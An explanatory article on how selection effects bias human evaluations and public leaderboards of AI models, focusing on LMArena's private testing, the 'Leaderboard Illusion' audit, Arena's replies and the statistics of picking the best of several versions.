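# Selection effects in which model outputs reach human evaluators

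## How model outputs reach human evaluators

In human evaluation of AI, people read what a model produces and judge it. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, list some uses of these judgments: developers watch user ratings for signs that a new release has got worse, buyers choose products from public rankings built on votes, and developers train models on human judgments of which answers are acceptable.

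Human evaluators read only some of what a model can write. A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, usually generates text partly at random, so the same question can produce a different answer each time. Its developer often has several versions to choose from. A person or program therefore selects which outputs the evaluators see, and someone later decides which of their verdicts to make public.

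### Selection effects

Suppose a model answers one question ten times, and a perfect judge would grade the answers 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10, for an average of 5.5. If the developer shows evaluators only the top three answers, and they correctly grade them 8, 9 and 10, their average is 9. This is 3.5 points higher than the model's actual average, even though the evaluators made no mistakes.

A selection effect is a bias that arises when someone chooses which outputs or results people see in a way related to how good they look. Suppose a developer has ten answers, scored 1 to 10 for quality, and shows evaluators only the best three, which average 9. If the developer had drawn three at random, the average over many draws would be 5.5. A single random draw could still mislead, since one of the 120 possible sets of three is the 8, 9 and 10, but it would be as likely to mislead downwards as upwards,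 and drawing more answers would reduce the error. Adding evaluators would not correct the hand-picked sample, because a thousand people grading the same three answers would still settle on 9 with great confidence.

A non-random choice of which outputs to show evaluators is harmless if it is unrelated to quality. For example, showing the three answers that the server finished first is fine if quick answers are no better or worse than slow ones. That may be false, because quick answers tend to be short and evaluators may care about length. Showing the three best answers would provide good evidence about the model's best work, but not about its typical work.

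### From the model to the voter

The choices that determine which outputs reach evaluators are easiest to see by following one answer to a public ranking. The best-documented ranking is Arena, a website where anyone can put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. It launched in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena.

The developer makes the first selection by choosing a model version. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), an audit of Arena, developers usually end development with several finished candidates that are close in overall quality but stronger on different tasks. The developer also chooses settings, such as the standing instructions that precede every conversation (the system prompt), the amount of reasoning the model does before it replies, and the software around it. Settings matter enough that Arena ranks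 them separately. Its *Leaderboard Changelog*, for example, has one entry for Claude Opus 5 at "high" effort and another at "max". Arena's policy of April 30, 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, allows the provider of a public model to choose the system prompt. The sentence allowing this is missing from Arena's undated *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, which appears to be the later text because it also covers agent tasks.

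The model version that people vote on may differ from the one they can use afterwards. In April 2025, Willison (2025) reproduced a statement in which Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that its entry for Llama 4 Maverick was a customized model, optimized for human preference. A developer can also change a hosted model without notice. In late 2023, Arena began counting votes separately for two dated versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and found that the March version scored 1201 and the June version 1152, although it could not rule out that the voters had changed rather than the model.

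The next step is to choose one of the many answers the model could give. Whoever runs the model can send the first answer it produces, or generate several and send the best, a practice called best-of-n. A researcher or marketing team can pick the answer by hand for a paper or product demonstration, and a program can pick it inside a product. An Arena voter sees one reply from each model and can't tell how many answers each model generated.

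Removing failures is a less obvious form of the same selection. Models sometimes refuse a request, stop partway through an answer or return an error, and a researcher cleaning the data may drop these cases because they are not really answers. In the invented example, dropping only the two worst answers raises the average from 5.5 to 6.5. Whether removing failures is legitimate depends on the type of failure. A network fault that affects every model equally has no bearing on which model is better, but a refusal is something the model's users would encounter too. The Arena voting log that Chen and colleagues analysed has a flag for refusals, so an analyst can include or exclude them.

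Because human evaluation costs money, a program often decides which outputs or systems people will grade. This prefilter may be an automatic score or a second model acting as judge. It passes on the outputs evaluators would like best if its scores track their preferences, but otherwise it can discard those outputs without the evaluators knowing.

Researchers choose the prompts in most private studies, but on Arena the voters do. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the founding paper, explains that the site offers no preset questions so that the mix of prompts will resemble real use. That mix reflects the people who choose to visit the site, and 77% of the conversations in the first 240,000 or so votes were in English. The platform also has some influence on the mix. Since March 2026, Arena has turned 10% of its ordinary chat sessions into votes between two models, and in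 May it began counting these votes in the rankings. According to Arena, they skew towards longer and harder questions and towards coding.

The platform also picks the opponent. Under Arena's April policy, at least one of the two models in every battle is publicly available, and at least 20% of battles involve only public models. Public models typically have equal chances of appearing, with some adjustments, such as favouring new or leading models. These choices could introduce bias if left uncorrected, but Arena can undo their effect because it sets the chances itself. Chiang and colleagues weight each vote by one over the probability that the site would draw that pair, so a pair that comes up often doesn't count for more. The platform can't make this correction for choices it can't see, such as how many drafts a developer threw away.

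The two answers appear side by side as "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation until they decide, and then picks a winner, declares a tie or marks both answers as bad. The vote is blind because the site reveals the models' names only afterward.

The site asks people to compare two answers rather than give each a mark out of ten because Chiang and colleagues thought it too hard to hold a large crowd to one grading standard. Later evidence supports this view, since voters became harder to please but still preferred the same answers. Chen and colleagues found that the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3% between 2023 and 2024 on fourteen pairs of unchanged models that were often compared in both years. Across all the pairs of unchanged models they studied, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend in 2024.

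According to Arena's *FAQ*, the official rankings count only votes cast while the models were anonymous. Arena also drops duplicates, conversations in which a model's identity leaks, and votes from people whose voting patterns look statistically abnormal. Most of this is routine data cleaning, but it can still bias the rankings. If one model names itself more often than others, the identity filter removes more of that model's conversations, and those may not be typical. Arena sometimes discards all votes from a given period. In July 2026 it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four rankings using only votes cast on or after July 1, and gave no reason in the entry.

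### From votes to a score

Arena turns the remaining votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model that gives each competitor a single score. If model A has score *a* and model B has score *b*, then

P(A beats B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

where e is the constant 2.718. Dividing top and bottom by e^a turns the right-hand side into 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)), which shows that only the gap between the two scores matters. Equal scores give each model a chance of one half. Adding the same number to every score changes no prediction, so the zero point is a convention, and a score says nothing about whether a model is good in any absolute sense. The gap *a* − *b* also has a direct meaning. It is the logarithm of the odds that A wins, or log-odds for short.

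A program estimates the scores from the recorded votes by finding the set of scores that would have made those votes most probable. When Arena adopted this method in 2023, it counted a tie as half a win and half a loss. Because the program fits all the scores together, it can place A relative to C through their results against B, even if no one has compared A and C directly.

Finally, Arena converts the scores to the chess rating scale, which changes only how they are presented. A 400-point difference on this scale means odds of 10 to 1. Since the natural logarithm of 10 is about 2.303, one unit of log-odds is worth 400 / 2.303, or about 174 points. Arena describes the conversion as multiplying by 400 and adding 1000, which gives the same scale if the scores are in base-10 logarithms. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), the post in which the site's founders introduced it, uses that base in its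 win formula.

Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* that Arena's first-ranked model was then beating the 20th-ranked model 58% of the time. The odds of a win were therefore 0.58 / 0.42, or about 1.38. Multiplying the natural logarithm of those odds, about 0.32, by 174 gives a gap of about 56 points between first place and 20th. A fairly small increase in score could therefore move a model past many rivals.

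### What the published number covers

Arena has different rules for publishing the scores of public and unreleased models. Once it starts testing a model that is already public, it does not pause or stop the test, and it publishes the score whatever the result. Developers can enter unreleased models under anonymous labels, as private variants, and can test several at once. Arena reports the results to the developer privately, and the developer may withdraw a variant before the test is complete. A variant's score appears on the public ranking only if that model is released. Arena then marks the score as preliminary until it has collected enough votes cast after the release, which could not have influenced the developer's choice of which variant to release.

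Each published score comes with a confidence interval, normally at the 95% level, which accounts for one source of error, the limited number of votes. If Arena repeatedly collected the same number of votes under the same conditions and computed an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the score that endless voting would produce. For 1,000 votes, the minimum in Arena's policy, against evenly matched opponents whose scores are known exactly, a rough calculation gives an interval of about 22 points either way. Four times as many votes would halve it.

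That is wide compared with the 56 points that separated first place from 20th, so Arena reports a "rank spread" beside each model's rank. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. Its worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose intervals extend above the lower end of its own.

The 95% guarantee holds for a score that someone decided to publish before seeing it, so it doesn't account for selection. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model on Arena, and the copies scored 1052 and 1069, with overlapping intervals. Both intervals were valid, but a developer who published only the 1069 would be publishing the luckier draw, and readers couldn't tell that from the interval. The problem grows with the number of copies tested. A single 95% interval has a 2.5% chance of lying entirely above the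 true score. If a developer tests ten identical copies, with independent votes, and publishes the highest score, that chance rises to about 22%.

There are three broad views of what to do about it. Singh and colleagues want Arena to publish the result of every version anyone tests there, with no option to withdraw a score. Arena holds that the purpose of testing is to pick out the best version: "A good benchmark should help people find the best model." Hays and colleagues assume that developers will enter extra candidates if it benefits them, and propose a ranking method under which they would gain little by doing so.

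## The case against letting developers choose which results count

On Arena, the developer of an unreleased model sees the model's score before the public does, and can keep the score private by not releasing the model. Singh and colleagues argue that this biases the ranking even if every voter is honest, and that it gives the biggest advantage to the companies that test the most. Willison reckoned that billions of dollars of investment now depend on these scores.

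### Why a withdrawable score is not a fair draw

When a developer tests several versions and publishes only the highest score, a lucky score is more likely to appear in public than an unlucky one. Singh and colleagues prove that this always pushes the published score upwards on average. Let F(x) be the chance that a single version scores x or less. If a developer tests N versions independently, and each has the same range of possible scores, the best of them scores x or less only if all of them do. The chance of that is F(x)^N, which is smaller than F(x) whenever N is at least 2 and F(x) is strictly between 0 and 1. The best of N is therefore more likely than a single version to beat any given mark, and the average difference is

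E[best] − E[one] = ∫ (F(x) − F(x)^N) dx

where E means the long-run average. The difference is above zero unless every version is certain to get the same score. As an invented example, suppose each of two versions is equally likely to score 1190 or 1210. One version alone averages 1200. The better of the two scores 1210 three times out of four, so it averages 1205.

The proof shows the direction of the bias but not its size, and Arena and its critics disagree sharply about the size. It also doesn't separate luck from quality. If the versions differ in quality, picking the top scorer tends to find a better model, and the developer has earned that part of the gain.

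Critics can accept this and still object, because developers don't all get the same number of tries. Singh and colleagues simulated two developers. The first had weaker models on average but tested several and published the best, while the second entered only one. The first developer's best model ranked above the second's only entry. That ranking may be accurate for the two models and still mislead readers about the developers, because the second may have had a better model that it never entered. Cohere, whose research lab led the study, argues that readers who see only the best attempt can't easily tell real progress from strategic optimization.

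### How the audit worked

The study grew out of Cohere's experience on the site. When the company entered a model called Aya Expanse, its researchers thought Arena was showing the model to voters less often than proprietary ones. They asked Arena about this in November 2024 and learned during the discussions that some providers (the companies and labs that supply models) were privately testing several variants at once.

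Cohere competes with the companies that the study criticizes, and eight of the thirteen authors worked there. Cohere's latest model, Command A, ranked 19th on Arena around the time the study appeared, according to The Logic. The paper discloses that some of its authors had submitted models, and The Decoder pointed out that Cohere might be losing out from the practices the paper criticizes. Arena had interests of its own. LMSYS (2024) said the project ran entirely on unconditional gifts of money, cloud credits and API credits (free use of a company's models through its programming interface).

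Reiter (2025), a commentator on evaluation who did not co-write the study, found it persuasive. He also found it discouraging, because Arena was one of the two language-model leaderboards he respected most. He was judging the published argument, however, and did not independently check the data.

For the audit, the authors combined about 2 million battles with saved copies of the public ranking from January 2024 to April 2025, covering 243 models from 42 providers. Arena removes private variants from the data it releases, so these records could not show how much private testing took place. To find the private variants, the authors wrote a program that took part in 5,864 battles on the site between January and March 2025, about 150 a day.

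The program usually began by asking both models "Who are you?" This helped identify the company behind a code name such as "kronus" or "enigma" and triggered Arena's identity filter, which kept the program's votes out of the ranking. As a further precaution, the program then asked a very easy question, such as what the capital of England is, and voted for a tie.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" attributes 27 private variants on Arena's main ranking to Meta, all from before the company released Llama 4. A smaller search of Arena's separate ranking for models that can read images found another 16, for a total of 43. The paper attributes ten variants to Google, seven to Amazon, and none to an academic lab. It attributes only three to OpenAI, although it names OpenAI among the main beneficiaries.

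A model's statement about its own origin is weak evidence. Kronus named Meta in 73 replies, but some attributions rest on a single reply. Arena was testing some experimental routers, programs that pass each question to another model, and most of these gave their name as ChatGPT. The authors recognized the routers by their code names. Replies from Nvidia's two variants named Meta's Llama as the base model, so someone else's modified Llama could have passed for Meta's own. The authors couldn't identify another 14 variants, so the absence of academic labs applies only to the variants they could attribute.

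Even so, the count for Meta is probably about right. Arena knows who entered each model, and in its published reply it didn't dispute the figure of 27. But the count may make Meta look more unusual than it was, because the search coincided with the run-up to a major Meta release. The authors say they may have undercounted providers that launched fewer models in those months.

They also suspect that the practice began before their search. A Google model took first place on November 14, 2024, an OpenAI model replaced it on November 20, and another Google model took the lead a day later. They think one company could hardly take first place twice in a week without testing several variants in parallel. That is plausible, but the dates alone don't show how many variants Google tested or how it chose between them.

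### Who could test privately

The audit shows who used private testing, but not who was allowed to use it. Singh and colleagues infer from the uneven counts that Arena told only certain providers they could enter several private variants, and call this an unstated policy.

In a point-by-point reply, *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena said that its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 1, 2024, and that any provider could enter as many variants as it liked, capacity permitting. It added that larger labs test more models because they develop more.

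The policy partly supports Arena. The version LMSYS updated on May 31, 2024, already contained the rules on anonymous testing, withdrawal and private results, so its readers could have learned that private testing existed and that some results would never appear.

The policy contains nothing about testing several variants at once, the practice that lets a developer pick the best one. A developer could therefore have read the whole policy in 2024 without realizing that a rival might be testing 27 variants. In its reply, Arena promised to state explicitly in a future version that every provider may test several variants at once.

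Arena also pointed out that it had tested nine pre-release models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. The audit's table lists six for Cohere. Both numbers could be right, because the audit sampled only some battles and stopped sampling in March. The authors say that Cohere entered its variants to measure the benefit of private testing, and that it had never tested privately before. If so, the nine tests show that Cohere could use private testing once it knew about it, but not that Arena had told every provider. Small companies such as Reka had private variants too, so access wasn't limited to large companies. Neither the paper nor the reply describes a provider that asked to test several variants and was refused, which would be the clearest evidence of favouritism.

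### Unequal exposure

The second complaint concerns how often voters see each model. Singh and colleagues define a model's sampling rate as the percentage of a day's battles in which it appears. Each battle has two models, so if 60 models were sampled equally, each would appear in about 3.3% of battles. The highest daily rate they recorded for any Google or OpenAI model was 34%, compared with 3.3% for Reka.

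These figures come from small samples. Google's enigma appeared in 52 of the 152 battles that the program played on January 31, and Reka's model appeared in 5 of 151 on March 9. Comparing each provider's highest rate also introduces a selection effect, because a provider with many models has more chances of an unusually high daily rate. Google had 25 public and private models on the site during the search, and Reka had one. But the gap is too large to be luck. If enigma's true rate had been 10%, the chance of seeing it 52 times in 152 battles would have been almost zero.

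Arena said it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience. The audit's daily figures partly support this. The daily rate for OpenAI's small GPT-4o mini never rose above 4.4%, not much higher than the rate for Reka's model, while Microsoft's openly available Phi-4 reached 12.6%. Rates varied a great deal within companies, so which company made a model was not the only factor.

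Other figures in the same table support the critics. On March 19, its busiest recorded day, OLMo 2 32B appeared in 5 of 151 battles, while an unreleased Meta variant called gaia appeared in 27. OLMo 2 32B, from the non-profit lab Allen AI, was also new, since its name dates it to March 2025. Arena's policy gave extra exposure to new models as well as leading ones, and according to the paper, every private variant counts as new. A company that keeps entering variants can therefore keep getting extra exposure, which leaves fewer battles for other developers' models.

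The authors also argue that the sampling rates broke Arena's own commitments. They say that Arena promised consistent sampling across models in a December 2024 policy, and that its founders had earlier proposed choosing the pairs of models whose next vote would reduce uncertainty the most. Showing visitors the best models can conflict with that goal. Once Arena knows a popular model's score precisely, more votes on it add little to the ranking, while the scores of rarely shown models stay uncertain.

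### Models that quietly disappear

Arena also retires models from its battles. At the time of the audit, its policy let it retire a model after 3,000 votes if the same series had two newer models "and/or" if more than three providers offered strictly better models at the same or a lower price. Singh and colleagues complained that outsiders couldn't check how Arena applied this rule. The rule didn't make clear whether one condition was enough, or which price counted for models that Arena hosted for free.

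Arena's published code listed 47 models as retired. The audit reported that 205 of the 243 public models had been "silently deprecated", meaning they had averaged ten or fewer battles between March 3 and April 23, 2025.

The figure of 205 silent withdrawals is probably too high. The paper says that 66% of the silently withdrawn models were open-weight (anyone can download them) or fully open-source (downloadable under a more permissive licence). That would be about 135 models, but the audit covered at most 124 such models. The numbers fit if 205 is the number of all inactive models, including those that Arena had listed as retired. In that case, Arena withdrew about 160 models without listing them, more than three times the number it listed as retired.

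The share of models that had become inactive varied less by type than the authors' language suggests. By their count, it was 80% for proprietary models, 87.8% for open-weight models and 89% for open-source ones. Arena accepted the complaint about openness and promised to mark retired models clearly. The authors also argue that withdrawing models makes the remaining scores less reliable.

### Data as a second advantage

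Private testing and frequent exposure bring a developer data as well as votes. A company that runs its own model receives every question that visitors put to it. Singh and colleagues used battle counts to estimate each provider's share of this traffic:

| Recipients | Estimated share of Arena data |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 20.4% |
| Google | 19.2% |
| All proprietary models, including those two companies' | 61.4% |
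| 83 open-weight models together | 29.7% |
| 41 fully open-source models together | 8.8% |

Arena objected that the paper's 8.8% figure for open models left out open-weight models such as Llama and Gemma, and that Arena's own statistics gave 40.9%. Most of this disagreement is about definitions. In the May 2025 version of the paper, the 8.8% covers only fully open-source models. Adding the open-weight models gives 38.5%, close to Arena's figure.

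Even if open models had received a larger share of the data, the large companies could still have gained most, because Meta's Llama models count as open. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together received an estimated 62.8% of the data, 68 times the combined share of Allen AI, Stanford, Princeton and Berkeley. But this ratio doesn't prove unfair treatment, since a company that enters more models will receive more questions under any rules.

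Developers can get more prompts by entering private variants. The authors report that Cohere's share of prompts rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three. Hosting also affects how much data a developer gets. LMSYS said it would share at most 20% of the votes with a model's provider, and that it limited data releases to reduce the risk of overfitting, in which a model learns the peculiarities of a test rather than the skill the test is meant to measure. This limit gives little protection against a company that hosts its own model, because the company sees every question its model receives, even if it doesn't see who won.

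Old questions help a developer prepare only if future ones resemble them. Arena's questions are supposed to be hard to prepare for because visitors keep writing new ones. "The Leaderboard Illusion" examined 197,217 single-question conversations that Arena had sent to Cohere's models and found that 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025, or 9% counting very similar prompts. Most questions were new, but a developer with a large collection would have seen some of the next month's questions in advance, along with a good sample of the topics and styles that visitors prefer.

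To test how much such data could help, the researchers gave three copies of a small Cohere model the same amount of training, but with 0%, 30% or 70% of the examples coming from Arena. The rest came from Cohere's own collection of instructions, mathematics, code and multilingual tasks. They then tested each copy on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts collected from Arena. OpenAI's GPT-4o compared each copy's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small Meta model, and picked the better answer.

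The share of wins rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 42.7% with 30% Arena data and 49.9% with 70%. The last figure is 112% higher than the first. The authors call this a conservative estimate because they did little to tune the training and large companies have more data. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the three copies scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9% respectively. The authors conclude that the gains were specific to Arena-style questions.

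Arena correctly replied that ArenaHard is a fixed test with an automatic judge and no human votes, so the result doesn't show that a model would gain 112% on Arena itself. The paper cites a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard results and Arena rankings, but a test can predict rankings well for ordinary models and poorly for a model trained on the same kind of questions.

The experiment also doesn't show why the Arena data helped, because it didn't include a copy trained on ordinary conversations from another source. That training might have improved the copy's answers just as much. The MMLU results can't rule this out, because a model can learn to write better answers without getting better at multiple-choice questions. A test of open-ended questions from outside Arena would have been more informative. The result does make it likely that Arena data helps a small model answer Arena-like questions,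 at least as scored by an automatic judge.

Singh and colleagues have no direct evidence that any company used the data this way, though they consider it likely given the rewards for a high rank. Doing so wouldn't necessarily have broken the rules, since LMSYS openly offered data to providers that wanted to improve their models.

Singh and colleagues' abstract for NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference, keeps the main figures from the May version but removes the companies' names. Meta becomes "one provider", which tested 27 private variants before releasing a model that took second place. The training claim is also more precise, with the 112% gain now reported on ArenaHard instead of "on the arena distribution".

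## The case for private testing and for choosing the best version

Arena defends private testing by arguing that a developer with several candidate models has to pick one to release, with or without outside input. AI companies already test many variations "within their own closed doors", it says, and a public site lets ordinary users influence the choice. Pre-release testing is a large part of Arena's work. By April 27, 2025, it had run more than 300 such tests and evaluated more than 400 public models.

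### Why voters should do the choosing

Without voters, a developer would probably rely on internal benchmarks, which are fixed sets of automatically marked tasks. These can miss faults that users notice at once. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten AI agents each train a chat assistant from the same base model, then asked people at a conference and online to compare the assistants in blind votes. The assistant with the highest score on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, came eighth of ten with the voters. In 8.6% of its answers, its reasoning was so long that it reached the length limit, and the site had to prompt it for a final answer.

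Some automatic tests matched the voters much better. On WildBench, a language model grades chat answers, and its ranking of the ten assistants had a correlation of 0.95 with the voters' ranking (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). A developer could therefore learn a good deal about what voters like without using Arena. But WildBench was the closest match out of 20 benchmarks, so some of the agreement may be luck, and only a comparison with human votes can show that it predicts them well.

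If votes are the better guide, users gain when a developer releases the version they prefer. LMArena calls it "a positive thing" when testing and data help models suit the preferences of millions of people. Arena similarly defends showing the leading models more often by saying that visitors then get better answers.

Because Arena publishes scores only for released models, a developer can't advertise the result of a version it keeps private. It can still release whichever version had the luckiest test, so the defence of private testing depends on new votes to correct that version's score.

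Arena's case rests on the view that a ranking should help people find the best model, and any search for the best leaves weaker candidates behind. Arena also holds that any sizeable rise in score requires a substantially better model. If a version keeps its lead when new people vote, it is better by those people's standards, no matter how many other versions the developer discarded.

### Choosing, then measuring again

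An invented example shows how much of a winning score reflects the model's quality. Suppose version A's true score is 1200 points and version B's is 1210, and a short test scores each version 20 points too high or too low, independently and with equal chance. The developer releases whichever version scores higher, which is B three times out of four. The released version's true score averages 1207.5 points, but its test score averages 1217.5.

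A coin toss between A and B would have given users a version worth 1205 on average. The test tended to find the better version, which brought a real gain of 2.5 points. The remaining 10 points are a noise gain, which comes from luck in the votes and can't be expected to recur. The balance depends on how much the versions differ. If B deserved 1250, it would win every time, and the real gain would be 25 points with no noise gain. According to The Decoder, LMArena made a similar argument against the audit, objecting that the audit's simulations treated all versions as equally strong when real versions often differ.

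Medical researchers deal with the same problem by running two trials. They may give several doses of a drug to small groups of patients, pick the most promising dose, and then test it on new patients. They rely on the second result because it wasn't used to choose the dose. In the example, a second test of the winning version would average 1207.5, its true score, even if that test were as imprecise as the first.

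The parallel supports private testing only if the second measurement is separate from the first. For a long time it wasn't, at least when a score first appeared, because Arena listed a privately tested model once it had 2,000 votes counted from the start of testing. The votes used to pick the winner could therefore also supply its first public score. In its 2025 reply, Arena promised to mark scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in, but only where more than ten models were privately tested at the same time. The 2026 policy drops the condition on the number of models.

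Arena's policy requires fresh votes but doesn't specify whether the votes from the private test are discarded. If Arena counts both, some of the luck from the private test stays in the score. With equal numbers of old and new votes, the winner in the example would average 1212.5, still 5 points too high, and the excess would shrink as more new votes came in.

The second trial also has to test the same thing as the first. The Decoder reported that the ordinary Llama 4 Maverick did significantly worse on Arena than the customized version Meta had entered first. New votes on the customized version could have confirmed its score, but they would not have measured how well the ordinary version performed.

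Medical researchers are also supposed to report the second trial, whatever the result. Arena's rule against halting tests of public models meets this requirement.

### Which people, and which questions

New votes can show that a version's lead wasn't luck, but they still come from the kind of people who visit Arena, asking the kind of questions those people ask. In *$100M in eight months*, Arena's chief executive, Angelopoulos, compares the site to a democracy, in which voting "allows us to represent people". But Arena has no register of eligible voters, and its votes come from whoever chooses to take part.

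For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited and paid 23,404 people in the United States and Britain, from groups defined by age, ethnicity and politics, to compare 28 models in conversations of at least three turns. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.3 for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political ones. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and tenth among Britons aged 55 and over. A developer that chose a version based on young Americans' votes might therefore release one that older Britons liked much less.

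All three researchers work for Prolific, which sells access to survey participants and so benefits if the choice of participants matters. Their results also give the defenders some support, because Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall and on each of the four specific qualities that people judged. A strong enough model can therefore win with very different voters.

Similar splits appear in Arena's own votes. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) examined votes from April to July 2025 and found pairs of models whose order reversed depending on the prompt's language. The paper's examples are the pairs with the highest reversal rates, so most pairs presumably show less disagreement.

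Another worry is that voters reward flattery, so letting them choose would give users a more flattering model. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) checked this in Arena's votes and two other human preference datasets. The preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often came where agreeing with the user was appropriate. This is weaker evidence that voters prefer flattery than critics of preference voting might expect.

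### Whether the gains carry over

*From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) found a rank correlation of 0.73 between 13 models' Arena scores and their average scores on eight skills derived from benchmarks, though the agreement varied a lot from skill to skill.

The results for programming are mixed. Arena's coding ranking had a rank correlation of 0.62 with the ranking in *Copilot Arena* (2025) and 0.68 with the one in *BigCodeArena* (2025), both of which also rely on people's preferences. But *EDIT-Bench* (2025), which tests whether models can follow instructions to edit existing code, found a correlation of only 0.11 across 30 models. One likely reason is that most coding questions on Arena contain no code.

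These figures don't settle the argument about selection, because they compare models from different companies. Some of those models are better than others at nearly everything, so most sensible measures will agree to some extent. A developer choosing among its own near-equal versions sees much smaller differences, which could be in tone or length even if the ranking as a whole tracks ability. To find out whether they reflect ability, someone has to improve a model using votes and then measure it by other means.

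Huang and colleagues came close to doing this. After the first round of voting, each agent received the 213 to 276 comparisons that involved its assistant and had three more days to improve it. The revised assistants then went through a new round of voting. The researchers used NVIDIA's assistant, built from the same base model, as a fixed reference, and adjusted the scores for answer length and formatting. As the defenders would predict, eight of the ten assistants gained ground on NVIDIA's in the new votes, and the median gain across all ten was 28 points.

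Benchmark scores barely changed, with a median change of 2 points on a scale where 0 is the base model and 100 is NVIDIA's assistant. Assistants that gained more with voters did not tend to gain more on benchmarks, and the correlation between the two changes was −0.19. Yet in the first round, the voters' ranking and the benchmark ranking had agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.73. So even when two rankings agree, a gain on one may not appear on the other.

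These gains differed greatly between two of the assistants. The one trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had ranked last with the voters and closed 172 points of its gap to NVIDIA's. Its median answer grew from 61 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 508, which probably helped users, since many of its earlier answers had been very short. The one trained by MiniMax M3.1 Flash gained 68 points with people but lost 18 on the benchmarks, mostly because its answers no longer ended in the format that the scoring programs required. That loss may not matter much. A more serious change was that its score for helping with harmful requests rose from 2.6 to 24.5, which blind votes on ordinary questions are unlikely to reveal.

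The experiment is limited evidence about Arena. The agents trained on the votes, which is a stronger use of them than choosing among finished versions. The agents could also use other data, and none got the extra three days without the votes, so the votes may not have caused the gains. With only ten assistants, a correlation has to exceed about 0.65 to be distinguishable from chance, so the experiment could have missed some carry-over to benchmarks. Still, the result fits the audit's experiment with Arena training data, where the gains didn't extend to MMLU either.

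The defenders' principle therefore applies more narrowly than they usually claim. A gain that persists in new votes is an improvement for people like Arena's voters, on questions like theirs. For a hospital or bank, such a gain is a reason to shortlist the model and then test it on the organization's own work.

### Who pays for Arena

Arena was still a university project when the audit searched for private variants in early 2025. The founders set up a company that April, and LMArena promised in the announcement that the ranking would "never be biased towards (or against) any provider". In September 2025 the company began selling AI Evaluations, a service that analyses how a customer's model performs with Arena's users. LMArena (2026) named OpenAI, Google and xAI, whose models it ranks, among the laboratories it works with, and said its revenue came from paid evaluations for laboratories and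 other businesses.

In June 2026, Angelopoulos announced that Arena's annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was $100 million, up from about $30 million in December. He acknowledged that this income is consumption-based and not recurring, according to Constantin (2026) in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business*. On October 8, Arena announced that it had raised another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *短短 10 个月几乎翻倍*. UA.News gave the same figures in *Arena raises $200M at a $3.1B valuation* and credited TechCrunch.

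This revenue can't explain the practices that the audit criticized, because Arena had no paid product at the time, but it could affect whether Arena tightens its rules now. Publishing every private result, or capping the number of versions, would make testing less attractive to laboratories, and Arena's consumption-based income falls when customers test less. The post that launched AI Evaluations doesn't make clear whether the paid service includes private tests of unreleased models. If it doesn't, Arena has less financial reason to avoid stricter rules, though it would still have to impose them on companies whose business it wants.

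In that post, LMArena promised to evaluate every publicly released model by the same method "regardless of any commercial interest". It also promised to keep the ranking free and to offer flexible pricing to non-profit institutions and open-weight models. The founders had argued earlier that the company's success would depend on staying neutral and keeping the community's trust. The argument has some merit, because a laboratory gains little from ranking first if everyone thinks it paid for the position.

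But a promise to use the same method for everyone addresses only the charge that Arena might favour a customer when it turns votes into scores, not the critics' other complaint that some laboratories have the resources to test many more versions than others.

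## How much does picking the best version raise a score?

The gain in score from testing several versions depends on how many a developer tests, how much they differ in quality and how many people vote on each. A short calculation separates the part of the gain that comes from better quality from the part that comes from luck. It also explains much of the disagreement between Arena and its critics, who were measuring different things.

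### The arithmetic of a winning score

Suppose a developer tests N versions of a model. Each version has a true score, which is the score it would reach with unlimited votes. The true scores have a standard deviation of t points, so if they follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of them lie within t points of their average. Luck in the votes moves each measured score away from the true one, and these errors have a standard deviation of s points.

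Independent variations combine by adding their squares, so the measured scores have a spread of √(t² + s²). The highest of them exceeds the average version's true score by an average of

excess = m(N) × √(t² + s²)

where m(N) is the average value of the largest of N random draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and spread 1. It is 0.56 for two draws, 1.54 for ten, 2.00 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. The first few versions therefore matter most. Going from one version to ten raises m(N) by 1.54, and testing another 40 raises it by only 0.71.

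If both variations follow bell curves, luck accounts on average for s² / (t² + s²) of any version's lead over the average, including the winner's. This fraction is luck's share of the total variation. The part of the winner's lead that comes from luck is the noise gain, and the rest is the real gain.

The number of votes determines s. Singh and colleagues calculate that after n votes against equal opponents, luck gives a score a spread of 2 / √n in log-odds, or 347.4 / √n Arena points. That is 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 after 3,000. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the announcement of the site's open-source ranking code, includes a sample ranking in which the ten leading models have spreads of about 3 to 8 points, so these values are realistic.

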